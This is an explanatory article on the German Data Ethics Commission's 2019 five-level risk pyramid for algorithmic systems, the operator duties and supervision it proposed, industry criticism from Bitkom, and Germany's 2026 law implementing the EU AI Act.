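# The German Data Ethics Commission's graded obligations for algorithmic systems and its proposed EU regulation

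## The Data Ethics Commission and its five levels of potential harm

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) was a body of 16 experts who advised Germany's federal government on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018 and 2019. On 23 October 2019 it presented its final report, the Opinion, which has 240 pages and 75 recommendations. The members proposed that the legal duties on an algorithmic system should grow with the harm it could do, and they sorted systems into five levels, drawn as a pyramid. Co-chair Christiane Wendehorst pointed out in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the European Commission used a similar pyramid in similar colours when it proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021.

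### Mandate and members

In early 2018, the parties forming Germany's new government (CDU, CSU and SPD) promised a data ethics commission in their coalition agreement. In June, the interior and justice ministries drew up questions for it under three headings: algorithm-based predictions and decisions, AI, and data. The government set up the Data Ethics Commission on 18 July and gave it one year to answer them. Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein and one of the commission's 16 members, describes these events in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020).

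The same two ministries took the lead in choosing the members. Most sat in a personal capacity, but three seats belonged to institutions, which could send substitutes: the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) and the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI). Ten members were academics, five of them law professors. Wendehorst, a civil lawyer at the University of Vienna, co-chaired the commission with Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist at Cologne. Besides Hansen, the other members were the founder of a data science company and Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department. Hansen notes that few members had thorough training in ethics, despite the commission's name, and that lawyers outnumbered members from any other discipline.

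The commission's members met for at least two days a month, unpaid, and adopted the recommendations by consensus. *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (Hansen, 2021) reports that they reworked the wording until everyone found it acceptable enough, and nobody entered a dissenting vote. The president of the BDI and the head of the consumer federation therefore both agreed to a text that calls for licensing and bans. The need for consensus may help to explain why the text is precise about principles but leaves the numbers to others.

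Recommendations 1 to 35 concern data, and Recommendations 36 to 75 concern algorithmic systems. The government published an English executive summary, available as BfDI's *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019). An English translation of the whole Opinion was available by March 2020, when the International Institute of Communications announced it in *Germany opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2020).

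### Why algorithmic systems and not only AI

The government had asked about AI as a separate topic, but the members decided not to treat it as one. They wrote in the BfDI summary that AI is merely one variant of an algorithmic system and raises much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. Wendehorst later said that it is not useful to quarrel about the proper definition of AI, because the consequences may depend more on the existence of an algorithmic system than on how the algorithm was created. For example, a customer whom a bank's credit-checking software wrongly rejects is no better off if the software applies a statistician's formula than if it applies a model trained on past loans.

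Recommendation 36 requires an assessor to look at the whole sociotechnical system, meaning every component of an application and all the people involved, from the choice of training data to everyday use and later adjustment. In FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen gives the example of a spam filter, which hardly anyone understands but people can still reasonably use if it moves suspect messages into a folder and they check that folder regularly. The folder and the habit of checking it are part of the system, and they keep the potential for harm low.

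The Data Ethics Commission also distinguished three degrees of machine involvement in a decision. An algorithm-based decision is a human decision based wholly or partly on information calculated by an algorithm. An algorithm-driven decision is still formally a human one, but the system's output limits the person's real ability to decide otherwise. An algorithm-determined decision takes effect automatically, with no human decision in the individual case.

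*An AI test for Europe* (Weizenbaum Institute, 2021), by Ferdinand Müller, Martin Schüßler and Elsa Kirchner, describes software that judges in the United States have used to estimate how likely a suspected offender is to reoffend. If a judge weighs the score along with everything else in the file, the decision on bail is algorithm-based. If the judge hardly ever departs from the score because of workload or fear of blame, the decision is algorithm-driven, even though the software is the same. If the score alone kept the suspect in custody, the decision would be algorithm-determined.

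The middle category is the useful one because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts only decisions made solely by automated means, so a decision can fall outside it if a person signs off at the end. The Data Ethics Commission thought that systems in the two categories where a human still makes the decision could influence people's lives almost as much as fully automated ones, and it wanted protection to cover them too.

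### How the grading works

This definition covers an enormous number of programs, most of them harmless. The grading determines which of them the law should regulate. It is based on a system's criticality, meaning its potential for harm, which the assessor judges by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

Severity depends on five things, according to the BfDI summary:

- the importance of the rights and interests at stake, such as privacy, life and physical integrity, or freedom from discrimination;
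- how much harm an individual could suffer, including harm that is hard to express in money;
- the number of people affected;
- the total harm;
- the harm to society as a whole, which may be far greater than the sum of the individual harms.

The last item lets an assessor count damage to, say, an election, even where no single voter could show a loss.

To judge likelihood, the assessor considers the role of the algorithmic components in the decision (using the three degrees of involvement), the complexity of the decision, its effects, and whether anyone can reverse those effects. Most people would put effects and reversibility under severity, since being irreversible makes a mistake worse, not more probable. The model's origins may explain why they are under likelihood instead. The five levels build on a scheme by the computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft, according to Heesen,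 Müller-Quade and Wrobel in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*. That scheme also had five classes, from no regulation to prohibition, but its two axes were the potential for harm and the chance of correcting a wrong assessment or obtaining a new one. The Opinion seems to have kept the possibility of correction as one factor under likelihood.

The assessor then has to consider who operates the system. Both the severity and the likelihood of harm may depend on whether the operator is the State or a private company and, for companies, on their market power. The operator presumably matters because people can leave a small online shop but cannot choose a different tax office. Heesen and colleagues give this idea much more prominence, making the individual's room for manoeuvre one of only two dimensions in their own assessment. The Data Ethics Commission recommended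 treating public authorities' systems, as a general rule, as particularly sensitive and requiring at least a comprehensive risk assessment for them. Since that requirement otherwise begins at Level 2, a public authority's system would seldom count as Level 1.

The Data Ethics Commission named factors for assessing potential harm but gave no weights, thresholds or formula for combining severity with likelihood. If one system will almost certainly do slight harm to a million people and another will, very rarely, kill somebody, two careful assessors could put them on the same level or two levels apart without either misreading the text. Recommendation 37 calls on the legislator to write a single criteria-based assessment scheme that applies to all algorithmic systems and rests on the Opinion's general principles, which include human dignity, self-determination, privacy and democracy. Recommendation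 39 offers the five levels only as "a useful first stage".

### The five levels

| Level | Potential for harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | Drinks machine; controlled spam filter |
| 2 | Some | Dynamic pricing |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Personalised pricing |
| 4 | Serious | Personalised pricing by a company with market power |
| 5 | Untenable | Autonomous weapons |

The examples come from Hansen, who illustrated the three middle levels by starting with dynamic pricing and adding first personalisation, then market power. The table assigns one step to each level, which is the natural reading. David Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, likewise gave prices based on customers' profiles as an example of significant risk. The level depends heavily on context, so the same software may move from Level 3 to Level 4 when the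 seller is dominant and its customers have nowhere else to go.

Specific regulation begins at Level 2 and becomes stricter from there, up to a complete or partial ban at Level 5. The members did not expect algorithmic systems to be spread evenly across the levels, and Wendehorst said that most need no regulation at all.

### Systems that fall between levels

AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that campaigns on automated decision-making, welcomed some of the recommendations but found others "blurry". It doubted that an overarching model could sort systems neatly. In a comment that Meyer quotes, it said that there are thousands of existing systems and that "several of them might fall between categories".

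Some of these problems arise with any scale. The Opinion separates "significant" from "serious" harm without defining either, but a legislator could define both, and borderline cases would then be no worse than they are in tax law. A deeper difficulty is that one system can have many uses, and Heesen and colleagues stress that it may be unproblematic in one setting and highly critical in another. The Data Ethics Commission had allowed for this by grading each application in its setting. Every new use therefore needs its own grade, so AlgorithmWatch's estimate of thousands seems too low.

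Müller, Schüßler and Kirchner concluded that a single scale is unsuitable, and their Weizenbaum Institute proposal replaces the pyramid with a matrix. One axis shows risks from the technology itself, such as biased training data, opacity, or a model that keeps learning during use. The other shows risks from the application. They place a dating app high on the first axis because nobody can interpret its results, but low on the second because its users joined voluntarily and need not fear physical or financial damage. This puts it in the green zone. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, is high on both axes and falls in the red zone. It uses 137 parameters, and researchers found in 2016 that it overestimated how likely people of colour were to reoffend. Another group reduced this distortion by using fewer parameters, which could in theory move such a program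 from red to yellow.

The matrix is more useful to an operator than a bare "Level 4" because it shows what needs fixing. It answers AlgorithmWatch less well, since it still sorts systems into three colours, and systems can fall between colours too. The pyramid also already took technology into account, because the properties of the system count towards likelihood.

The grading looks weakest in its treatment of likelihood. Heesen and colleagues explain that engineers need to know how often the causes of an accident occur to calculate its probability, and for a new AI system they often don't. People may also suspect and fear harms, such as damage to a constitutional principle, without yet having solid evidence of them. Heesen and colleagues therefore treat grading as precaution rather than as defence against a known danger. They still think it is promising, although it simplifies heavily. The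 Opinion's factors also make most sense as precaution, because an assessor can check in advance whether a decision is complex or reversible, even when nobody can quantify the probability that it will go wrong.

### The drinks machine

Industry's main complaint was that the grading starts too low. Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, objected within weeks of publication. Jennifer Baker reports in *AI* that he thought the commission should have picked out a narrow group of high-risk algorithms instead of putting all algorithms under suspicion, and that assessing the risk of every algorithm would be unnecessary and impossible.

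Bitkom set out its full case on 2 April 2020 in a 46-page statement, *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020). The association called the Opinion an important contribution to public debate and approved of much in the recommendations on data, but it harshly criticized those on algorithms. It argued that the Commission claimed to follow a risk-based approach but defined it so widely that the decisive matter, where and how an algorithm is used, no longer made any difference. Bitkom said Germany would not build trust in digital technology by assigning a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. It warned that general regulation on that basis would create bureaucracy that helps nobody and could undercut the government's own strategy for promoting AI.

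Bitkom is clearly wrong about the drinks machine, which the text gives as an example of Level 1, for systems with zero or negligible potential for harm. Recommendation 39 rules out special oversight at this level and any requirements beyond the general quality rules that apply to every product. Berg's universal risk assessment is not in the text either, since Recommendation 49 requires a risk assessment only from Level 2 upwards. The pricing example also contradicts the charge that context is ignored, because it depends almost entirely on context.

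A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. Someone has to decide that a product belongs in Level 1 before its manufacturer has the freedom of that level, and the recommendations do not specify who. Wendehorst raised the same question about the European Commission's proposal in 2021, asking whether each provider or user assesses the risk or the legislator does. The threshold for leaving Level 1 is also low, since "some potential for harm" is enough, and a cautious company lawyer could find that in a great many programs. Without a published line between negligible potential for harm and some, neither Bitkom nor the Data Ethics Commission could know how many products made by Bitkom's members would fall under the new rules.

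## What each level would require of operators

The operator of a Level 1 system would have almost no duties beyond the quality rules that apply to every product. From Level 2 up, each level would keep the duties of the level below and add stricter ones.

| Level | What the operator owes | What the authorities may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special duties, except a label if people could mistake the machine for a person | No special control |
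| 2 | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to authorities, more information for the people affected | Ex-post controls and audits |
| 3 | As Level 2 | In addition, approval or a preliminary check before use |
| 4 | In addition, publication of factors, weightings, data and model | In addition, constant oversight through a live interface |
| 5 | To stop, completely or in part | Enforce the ban |

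The table includes both firm recommendations and tentative suggestions. According to the BfDI summary, the Data Ethics Commission recommended mandatory labelling from Level 2 and a full or partial ban at Level 5, and called a legal duty to publish a risk assessment "appropriate and reasonable". It was more tentative about licensing, which "may be justified" at Level 3 and "would be useful" at Levels 3 and 4, and about a live interface, which "may also be required" at Level 4. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing, *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019), likewise describes approval procedures as something legislators could introduce.

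The German text is firmer about the live interface. In the wording that Bitkom reprints, the Data Ethics Commission "fordert" (calls for) the possibility of continuous official control at Level 4. An authority would have to be able to inspect the system at any time but would not have to monitor it constantly.

### Transparency

From Level 2, operators would have to make clear when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system. They would have to do so at any level if people might mistake the machine for a human being in an ethically problematic way. On the day the Opinion appeared, the consumer federation vzbv (2019) noted that people do not always recognise a machine when it phones them. A program that books restaurant tables by phone can do very little harm, but its operator would still have to disclose its use.

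Bitkom called a general labelling duty impractical and feared that labels would make algorithms look dangerous. It argued that people whose request succeeds in full gain nothing from knowing that software handled it. It suggested considering a right to manual review for people who receive an unfavourable automated decision. That right would help somebody turned down by a bank more than a label would. But people can use it only if they know that software made the decision and that it went against them. A customer who sees one price on a screen may know neither, so the right to review and the label work better together.

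In Recommendation 52, the Data Ethics Commission favoured replacing the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR with graded safeguards, including ways for people to act against mistakes. Bitkom preferred this risk-based principle to a general prohibition, but warned against adopting new rules reflexively.

The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic, scope and intended consequences of fully automated decisions. Recommendation 46 would extend this right to all profiling, even if no decision follows, and later to algorithm-based decisions, with access depending on the level. Under Recommendation 47, an operator might in certain cases also have to explain the individual decision. For a loan, the general information might be that the software weighs income, debts and payment history, while the individual explanation might be that this applicant was turned down because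 of two missed payments last spring. The recommendation does not specify which cases would require an individual explanation.

Bitkom replied that legislators had discussed the wider right to information when they drafted the GDPR and had left it out for good reasons, which Bitkom did not give. The Data Ethics Commission had already acknowledged that its proposal might require a change in European law. The two disagreed less about individual explanations. Bitkom supported research into explainable AI and accepted explanations where they are technically feasible and respect competing rights, but it wanted new rules only in a few critical areas.

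Some systems affect society as well as the individuals they assess. Recommendation 48 would therefore give outsiders, mainly journalists and researchers, access to certain information, with safeguards for the operator. The Data Ethics Commission thought legislators should consider unconditional access for Level 4 systems that the State uses. This would presumably let anyone request the information without giving a reason.

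Level 4 also has the most far-reaching transparency duty. An operator might have to publish the factors in the calculation, their relative weightings, the data and the decision-making model. Bitkom asked to whom operators would owe this information and how the law would protect their trade secrets. Under Recommendation 41 the information would be public, which makes the protection of trade secrets more pressing. A lender's weightings may account for much of its software's value, and publishing them could also help applicants game the score. Confidential disclosure to an authority would avoid both problems, but it would not help a researcher or a rejected applicant. The recommendations include safeguards for operators when journalists ask for information but mention none for publication at Level 4.

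### Risk assessments and records

Operators of systems at Level 2 and above would have to publish a risk assessment, the most detailed of the duties. It would cover non-personal data and risks outside data protection, including risks to self-determination, bodily integrity, assets and ownership. Operators would describe the data and the model's logic and report on their quality and fairness, for example through error rates overall and for sub-groups.

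An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. If a system wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants, its overall error rate is 5%. But if 23 of those 50 come from a minority of 100 applicants, the rate is 23% for the minority and 3% for everyone else.

Bitkom objected that serious risk assessments are expensive, especially for small companies and start-ups. Drawing on experience with the GDPR's impact assessments, it said these are redundant except for new procedures with new purposes. The objection is partly convincing, because a shop installing a standard pricing tool that many others already use would learn little from writing an assessment from scratch. But a familiar tool can do new harm in a new setting, so the shop would still need to check its own use. A law could let it adopt the supplier's assessment and add details specific to that use. Recommendation 40 would allow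 this, because it proposes regulation "on an as-needs basis" and asks only for an appropriate assessment.

Bitkom also asked who would check whether an assessment is appropriate and who would define the measures of fairness. The recommendations leave both questions open. The choice of measure matters because common definitions of fairness can conflict. For example, a score can be equally reliable for two groups and still produce more false alarms in one of them.

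Operators would also have to keep records for the authorities. In Recommendation 50, the Commission calls for clearer rules on documenting data sets and models, including the level of detail and how long to keep the records. An inspector should be able to understand where the data came from, how the operator prepared them and what goal the model optimises. For "sensitive applications", operators would also have to log the program runs of software that could cause lasting harm. The recommendation does not link "sensitive" to a specific level.

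Bitkom called this record-keeping extremely time-consuming and said there were other ways to make systems traceable, but it named none in its comment. It cited a finding that 95% of companies did not think they could implement the GDPR completely. That is evidence of a real burden, though complete implementation is a demanding standard that few companies would claim to meet. The case for records is still strong, because an authority investigating a decision a year later can't reconstruct it without them.

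Recommendation 51 adds minimum standards for technical and mathematical quality, including data quality, security and mechanisms for correcting errors. It doesn't name a level either. Bitkom agreed that people would trust systems more if they could trace whether the results were right, but asked who would define the minimum. The English summary gives the task to "the standard-setting body", but the German term, *Normgeber*, means whoever makes the rules and would normally include the legislator.

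Many operators buy their software and could not complete these documents without the supplier's help. Hansen told Fortune (2019) that regulation helps companies because they know what guarantees to demand from suppliers. Unlike a large bank, a small shop may be unable to insist on such guarantees, but the duties would still apply to it.

Operators of critical systems would also have to appoint a contact person, who must cooperate with the authorities. Bitkom suggested combining this role with existing ones, such as data protection officer, which looks sensible and inexpensive. The Data Ethics Commission also considered a legal duty to declare adherence to an Algorithmic Accountability Code, on the "comply or explain" model. Bitkom wanted signing to remain voluntary.

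### Checks, licences and bans

At Level 2, an operator could start using a system without prior approval, but an authority could later demand information, examine the system or audit it. Wendehorst listed the stronger measures as licensing, then continuous audits, then always-on oversight through a live interface, with the authority more involved at each step.

Licensing affects operators most, because they cannot put a system into use until the authority approves it. The recommendations do not specify what an applicant must prove, how long approval may take or how a Level 4 licence would differ from a Level 3 one. In FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen stressed that the Opinion contains no draft laws or technical specifications and that others now had to make it concrete. That describes the commission's task fairly, but without such details companies cannot estimate the cost of the strictest duties.

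Whether a system needs a licence depends on who grades it, and Bitkom asked whether the operator or an authority would do so. *Datenethikkommission revisited* (Wendehorst, 2024) described the grading as reviewable and based on a catalogue of criteria. This suggests that operators could grade their own systems and authorities could correct the grades. An operator that wrongly chose Level 2 would then skip the licence, and the mistake might be discovered only in an ex-post control.

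In its comments on Recommendation 54, Bitkom also asked what an authority should compare a system with, since a model trained on biased decisions may only repeat what people did before. This is a good point about licensing, because refusing a system that discriminates less than the clerks it would replace could leave applicants worse off. But a fault in a widely used model affects many more cases than one clerk's prejudice does, so matching the old error rate should not be enough for a licence.

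The other objection is that a licence covers a system as it is on one day, while some systems keep learning. Bitkom argued that in theory only "locked" algorithms could then enter the market, unless the authority checked continuously. The live interface would allow such checks at Level 4, but the problem remains at Level 3, where the pyramid includes approval but no interface. A law would at least have to define which changes require a new licence.

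The recommendations also leave open how the interface would work. It could be a feed of summary figures, such as rejection rates by age group, which would show a sudden shift in outcomes. It could also let officials submit invented cases and see the results, which would help them find the cause of a shift. The recommendations do not specify whether officials could see personal data or stop a system, or who would have to respond to an alarm at night. Giving officials more powers would make the connection more useful to the authority but also more attractive to attackers.

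Level 5 systems would be fully or partially banned, but it is unclear which systems belong at that level. Bitkom asked which criteria put a system there and what decides between a full and a partial ban. Recommendation 1 lists indefensible uses of data, including total surveillance and the targeted exploitation of vulnerabilities, but it calls for "measures" against them, not specifically bans. Bitkom proposed instead that the law permit generally uncritical uses, prohibit generally critical ones and allow the grey area subject to adequate safeguards, but legislators would still have to decide which uses are critical enough to prohibit.

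Operators would also be liable for harm that these controls fail to prevent. Under Recommendation 74, a bank that uses an autonomous system to check creditworthiness would be at least as liable to its customers as if an employee had done the check. Bitkom asked what would replace fault, since negligence is hard to attribute to a machine. A court could perhaps ask what a careful employee would have done, but that standard becomes less useful as systems take on tasks no employee could perform.

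### One shop's pricing software

For example, the duties of an online shop that sells umbrellas would grow across the pricing steps that Hansen used. The Opinion indicates the level of the first step, and the levels of the other two are illustrative.

The shop first uses dynamic pricing, which the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a data policy think tank, describes as changing a product's price in response to market conditions, time or place. The price of an umbrella rises when it rains and stocks run low. An example in the full Opinion, which Bitkom quotes, puts such pricing just over the threshold for regulation because it could conceal discrimination. The shop is therefore at Level 2, so it labels its prices as algorithmic, publishes a risk assessment and answers the authority's questions.

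Bitkom thought it excessive to link pricing by supply and demand with hidden discrimination. If every customer sees the same price at the same moment, the risk seems small. But prices that vary by place could be consistently higher in districts where a particular minority lives, even if the software has no data on anybody's origin. A short assessment could check whether this is true of the shop's prices.

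Next, the shop uses each customer's past purchases and type of phone to estimate how much that person will pay. This takes it to Level 3. It keeps its earlier duties and may need a licence or preliminary check before it starts personalising prices. Because it now profiles its customers, Recommendation 46 would entitle them to information about the system's logic. Recommendation 53 is also relevant because the Data Ethics Commission wanted protection against discrimination based on group characteristics that the law does not yet cover, and owners of expensive phones might be such a group.

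Finally, the shop comes to dominate the umbrella market and reaches Level 4, even though its code has not changed. It may now have to publish the factors, their weightings, the data and the model, and give the authority a live interface. Customers could learn that their phone raises the price, but smaller competitors could copy the model. Market power grows gradually, and the recommendations do not specify when the shop would have to regrade its software or whether it could keep selling while it applied for a new licence.

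### Public authorities, courts and media platforms

Bitkom objected to requiring public authorities, as a general rule, to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. It argued that some public-sector applications are less critical than others and that the grading should reflect this. The objection is right for a system such as a library catalogue, which hardly needs a comprehensive assessment, though the words "as a general rule" allow for exceptions.

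Authorities would also have to keep giving reasons for individual decisions, which could rule out systems too complex to explain. Where software enforces rules automatically, a human should generally be able to override it in a specific case.

Recommendation 69 would confine algorithmic systems in law-making and the courts to peripheral tasks. Bitkom agreed that software must not replace judges or legislators, but wanted it to support judges, for instance by analysing earlier rulings in similar cases. As with reoffending scores, whether such analysis is peripheral depends on how much the judge relies on it.

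The Data Ethics Commission was much more favourable to automation in public administration, especially for services and benefits, and recommended that the law permit more of it. Bitkom gave the example of a fully automated building permit. If the permit burdened the applicant, they could first file a preliminary objection to bring the case before a human official, without having to argue the merits.

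In Recommendation 65, the Data Ethics Commission wanted the government to examine measures, possibly including licensing, against the dangers that platforms acting as gatekeepers to public debate pose to democracy. It was firmer in Recommendation 66, where it said these few operators should have to offer users a balanced selection of posts and information, at least as an additional option. It also wanted the government to consider requiring media intermediaries more generally to label social bots, disclose how they rank news and grant a right to post replies in timelines.

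Bitkom demanded empirical evidence before such serious intervention and saw no greater threat to diversity of opinion from these platforms than from broadcasters. The comparison does not help its case much, since private broadcasters in Germany generally need a licence. Bitkom also asked who would set the criteria for a balanced selection, which is harder to answer. If a government body set them, it would gain influence over the news people see, which could itself endanger the free formation of opinion that Recommendation 66 is meant to protect.

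## Sectoral supervisors and the national centre of competence

The Data Ethics Commission proposed to leave the legal powers with the authorities that already supervise each sector and to give them a national body of experts to call on. A banking supervisor, for example, knows how lenders work but may have nobody who can test a machine-learning model, and a data scientist experienced in testing such models may know little banking law.

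Under Recommendation 55, the federal government would expand and realign the responsibilities of existing authorities and set up new authorities where necessary. Sectoral authorities would hold most of the powers because they have expert knowledge of their fields. According to the Opinion's executive summary, they need enough money, staff and technical equipment. Under Recommendation 56, a national centre of competence for algorithmic systems would collect technical and regulatory expertise and help these authorities check whether systems comply with the law. The centre would have no powers over operators.

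A single authority for all algorithms could recruit specialists more easily than sectoral supervisors could, but its staff would have to learn about medicine, banking and road traffic, and many companies would answer to two supervisors for one product. The Data Ethics Commission was more open to centralisation in data protection. In Recommendation 4, it suggested that the government consider moving the supervision of companies to a federal authority if Germany's many data protection authorities could not apply the law uniformly. The federal states (Länder) would continue to supervise public bodies.

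### A suspected case of discrimination

Suppose customers complain to BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, that a bank's credit model treats women unfairly. BaFin obtains the bank's records and asks the centre to test the model. The centre compares applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment histories and finds that the model rejects 12% of the women and 8% of the men.

The test shows a gap but does not prove a breach of the law. The bank may reply that the model takes account of part-time work, which predicts missed payments and is more common among women. BaFin then has to decide whether this justifies the difference and, if not, what the bank must change. BaFin would also have to defend its order in court, with the centre's report as evidence.

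This division of labour works only if BaFin's officials understand the report. An official who cannot follow the statistics can do little except accept the centre's view, so the centre in effect makes BaFin's decision.

### Standards, codes and lawsuits

Several smaller recommendations support this arrangement. Because measures of fairness can conflict, the Commission supports work on technical and statistical standards for tests and audits, with separate standards for critical fields if necessary (Recommendation 57). It also recommends that the government promote technical standards from accredited standards organisations (Recommendation 63).

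Recommendation 59 proposes an Algorithmic Accountability Code, which a commission independent of the state would write. The code would follow the "comply or explain" principle, which normally lets a company depart from a code if it gives its reasons. But the Data Ethics Commission also wanted this code to bind operators, so it is unclear how far they could explain instead of complying. Quality seals, voluntary or mandatory, would show consumers which systems are reliable (Recommendation 60).

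Each company or public authority running critical systems would have a contact person to handle communication with supervisors (Recommendation 61). Advisory boards within the sectoral authorities would make sure official audits take account of civil society and the companies affected (Recommendation 62).

German law has long allowed competitors, competition associations and consumer associations to sue companies, and in Recommendation 64 the Data Ethics Commission said such lawsuits could play a key role in overseeing algorithms. In the credit case, a consumer association could sue the bank under anti-discrimination law without waiting for BaFin to act or for a rejected customer to authorise it. Its main difficulty would be getting evidence, since it could not demand the bank's records as a supervisor can. The published risk assessments would help, especially if they gave separate error rates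 for men and women.

### Two years without a centre

The consumer federation vzbv, then headed by former Data Ethics Commission member Klaus Müller, reported in its *Evaluierung* (October 2021) that it knew of no federal initiative to create the centre. The government had set up an observatory for AI in work and society, but vzbv found nothing in the observatory's remit about directly supporting supervisors.

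vzbv placed its hopes in the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, under which a market surveillance authority in each country would carry out technical tests of high-risk systems when other authorities asked. It wanted the government to equip the future German authority so that it could serve as the missing centre.

### Whether permanent help is constitutional

When Germany had to decide who would enforce the AI Act, vzbv proposed a federal centre that would advise other authorities on request. The proposal raised doubts about whether German law allows one authority to help others permanently, and vzbv commissioned a legal opinion. Roth-Isigkeit (2024), in *Die Einrichtung eines Kompetenzzentrums algorithmische Systeme im Rahmen der Umsetzung der KI-VO*, examined two possible obstacles.

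The first was the law on administrative assistance (Amtshilfe). The constitution obliges federal and state authorities to help one another, and this help can include technical investigations and expert opinions. By statute, however, help that is already part of an authority's own job does not count as administrative assistance. Helping others would be the centre's main job, so its work would probably fall outside the definition. Roth-Isigkeit did not think this ruled out the arrangement, because the rules describe one form of cooperation without forbidding others.

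The second obstacle was the ban on mixed administration (Verbot der Mischverwaltung). The federation and the states must each carry out their constitutional tasks with their own staff, resources and organisation, and it must be clear who is responsible for a decision. An authority may still use another's specialist knowledge if it has a good reason, such as needing particular skills to examine a very complex system, but it must keep the final say. Roth-Isigkeit cited a Federal Constitutional Court ruling on the joint agencies that administered the unemployment benefit known as Hartz IV. The court objected that software supplied by the federal side had limited the decisions municipalities could take.

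If none of a state authority's staff could understand the centre's advice, the authority could lose the final say. Its decisions would then resemble algorithm-driven ones, which are human only in form. Roth-Isigkeit also warned that problems could arise if authorities delegated most of their cases to the centre.

He found no decisive constitutional objection and considered this kind of cooperation urgently needed. He recommended that the law set three conditions:

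- authorities may use the centre only for particularly complex cases;
- the centre acts only at the request of the responsible authority;
- it gives reasons that allow officials to reach their own decision.

The vzbv wanted this answer, but the reasoning is convincing. The drawback is that every authority needs enough expertise to disagree with the centre, so the centre can reduce but not remove the need for specialists elsewhere.

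### The German law of 2026

EU countries had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, but Germany missed the deadline. The federal government sent its bill to implement the Act to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 9 March 2026 as paper 21/4594 (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). The governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, approved an amended version in committee on 10 June against the votes of the AfD and the Greens, while the Left abstained (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026).

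Two days later, ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that the law, known as the KI-MIG, had passed. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, cleared it in July, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). The law appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July 2026 and took effect the next day.

The enacted text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), divides supervision as follows:

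| AI systems | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| In products such as medical devices that already have a supervisor under EU safety law | The existing product authority |
| In banking, insurance and other regulated finance | BaFin in most cases |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, borders, justice and democratic processes | An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency |
| Used by public bodies of the states | Authorities named under state law |
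| Used by media providers for journalism or advertising | Authorities named under state law |
| Most others | The Federal Network Agency |

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) is best known as the regulator of energy, telecommunications, post and railways. Müller became its president in March 2022, after leaving vzbv.

Section 5 of the law creates a coordination and competence centre within the agency. The centre gives the other authorities expert support with complex decisions when they request it. It also coordinates their work, promotes uniform answers to cross-sector legal questions, offers training and recommendations for testing, and involves civil society, trade unions, business and researchers. The Bundestag added the training and testing task and provided for a joint committee of federal and state authorities.

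The credit case would now proceed much as the Data Ethics Commission imagined. A customer could complain to the Federal Network Agency, which would forward the complaint to BaFin and tell the customer it had done so. BaFin could ask the centre for help and would then decide. The bank would have to obey BaFin's order even while an objection or lawsuit against it was pending. BaFin could also use some of its inspection powers remotely through a programming interface, which resembles the live interface but does not require a permanent connection.

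The boundaries are less clear when a bank buys its scores from a credit bureau. The law lists 25 kinds of financial company under BaFin, and credit bureaus are not among them. The Federal Network Agency would therefore probably supervise the bureau that supplies the model, while BaFin would supervise the bank that uses it. In an April 2026 statement for the chambers of commerce, DIHK (2026) called the rules on supervisory structures partly opaque, and overlaps like this one support the complaint.

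### Why the government chose this structure

The German federal government considered a single authority for all AI systems but rejected it mainly for lack of time. It also rejected leaving all supervision to the states, because it wanted the law applied uniformly. It kept the existing product authorities so that companies would not face two sets of supervisors, and it used the centre to share scarce AI specialists among those authorities. The reasons for Recommendations 55 and 56 are similar.

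The Bundesrat wanted more centralisation. On 27 March 2026 it proposed deleting the clause on existing product authorities and giving their cases to the Federal Network Agency (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). State authorities do much of Germany's product supervision, so the states were in effect offering to give up some of their own responsibilities. The Bundestag kept the clause but said in an accompanying resolution that Germany should continue to pursue a "one-stop shop" as far as the federal system allows.

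The independent chamber is harder to justify. Its members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who may not take instructions in this role and must report to the Bundestag every year. The AI Act would have allowed the government to have the data protection authorities supervise police and border systems instead. The government declined, arguing that these authorities focus on fundamental rights, have no experience of product regulation and would compete for the same specialists. The point about specialists is fair. But fundamental rights are most at stake in police and border systems, so the authorities' focus on those rights seems to be a reason to choose them.

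Public bodies also face weaker enforcement than companies. Supervisors cannot fine them, and must normally hear from the authority that oversees a public body before taking measures against it. The Federal Network Agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the AI Act against a federal tax authority. If the two do not agree by the agency's deadline, the ministry takes over the case against its own subordinate. These exceptions run counter to the Data Ethics Commission's view that the State's systems should be treated as particularly sensitive.

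### Staffing

By the bill's estimate, the Federal Network Agency needed 43 posts, 33.2 for its new specialist tasks and 9.8 for support functions. These posts also have to cover the agency's own supervision, its advice to companies and a test environment for new AI systems, so the centre can have only some of them. The Federal Office for Information Security would need another 13. The government expected the public administration as a whole to face extra costs of about €49 million a year, of which the states and municipalities would bear €33 million.

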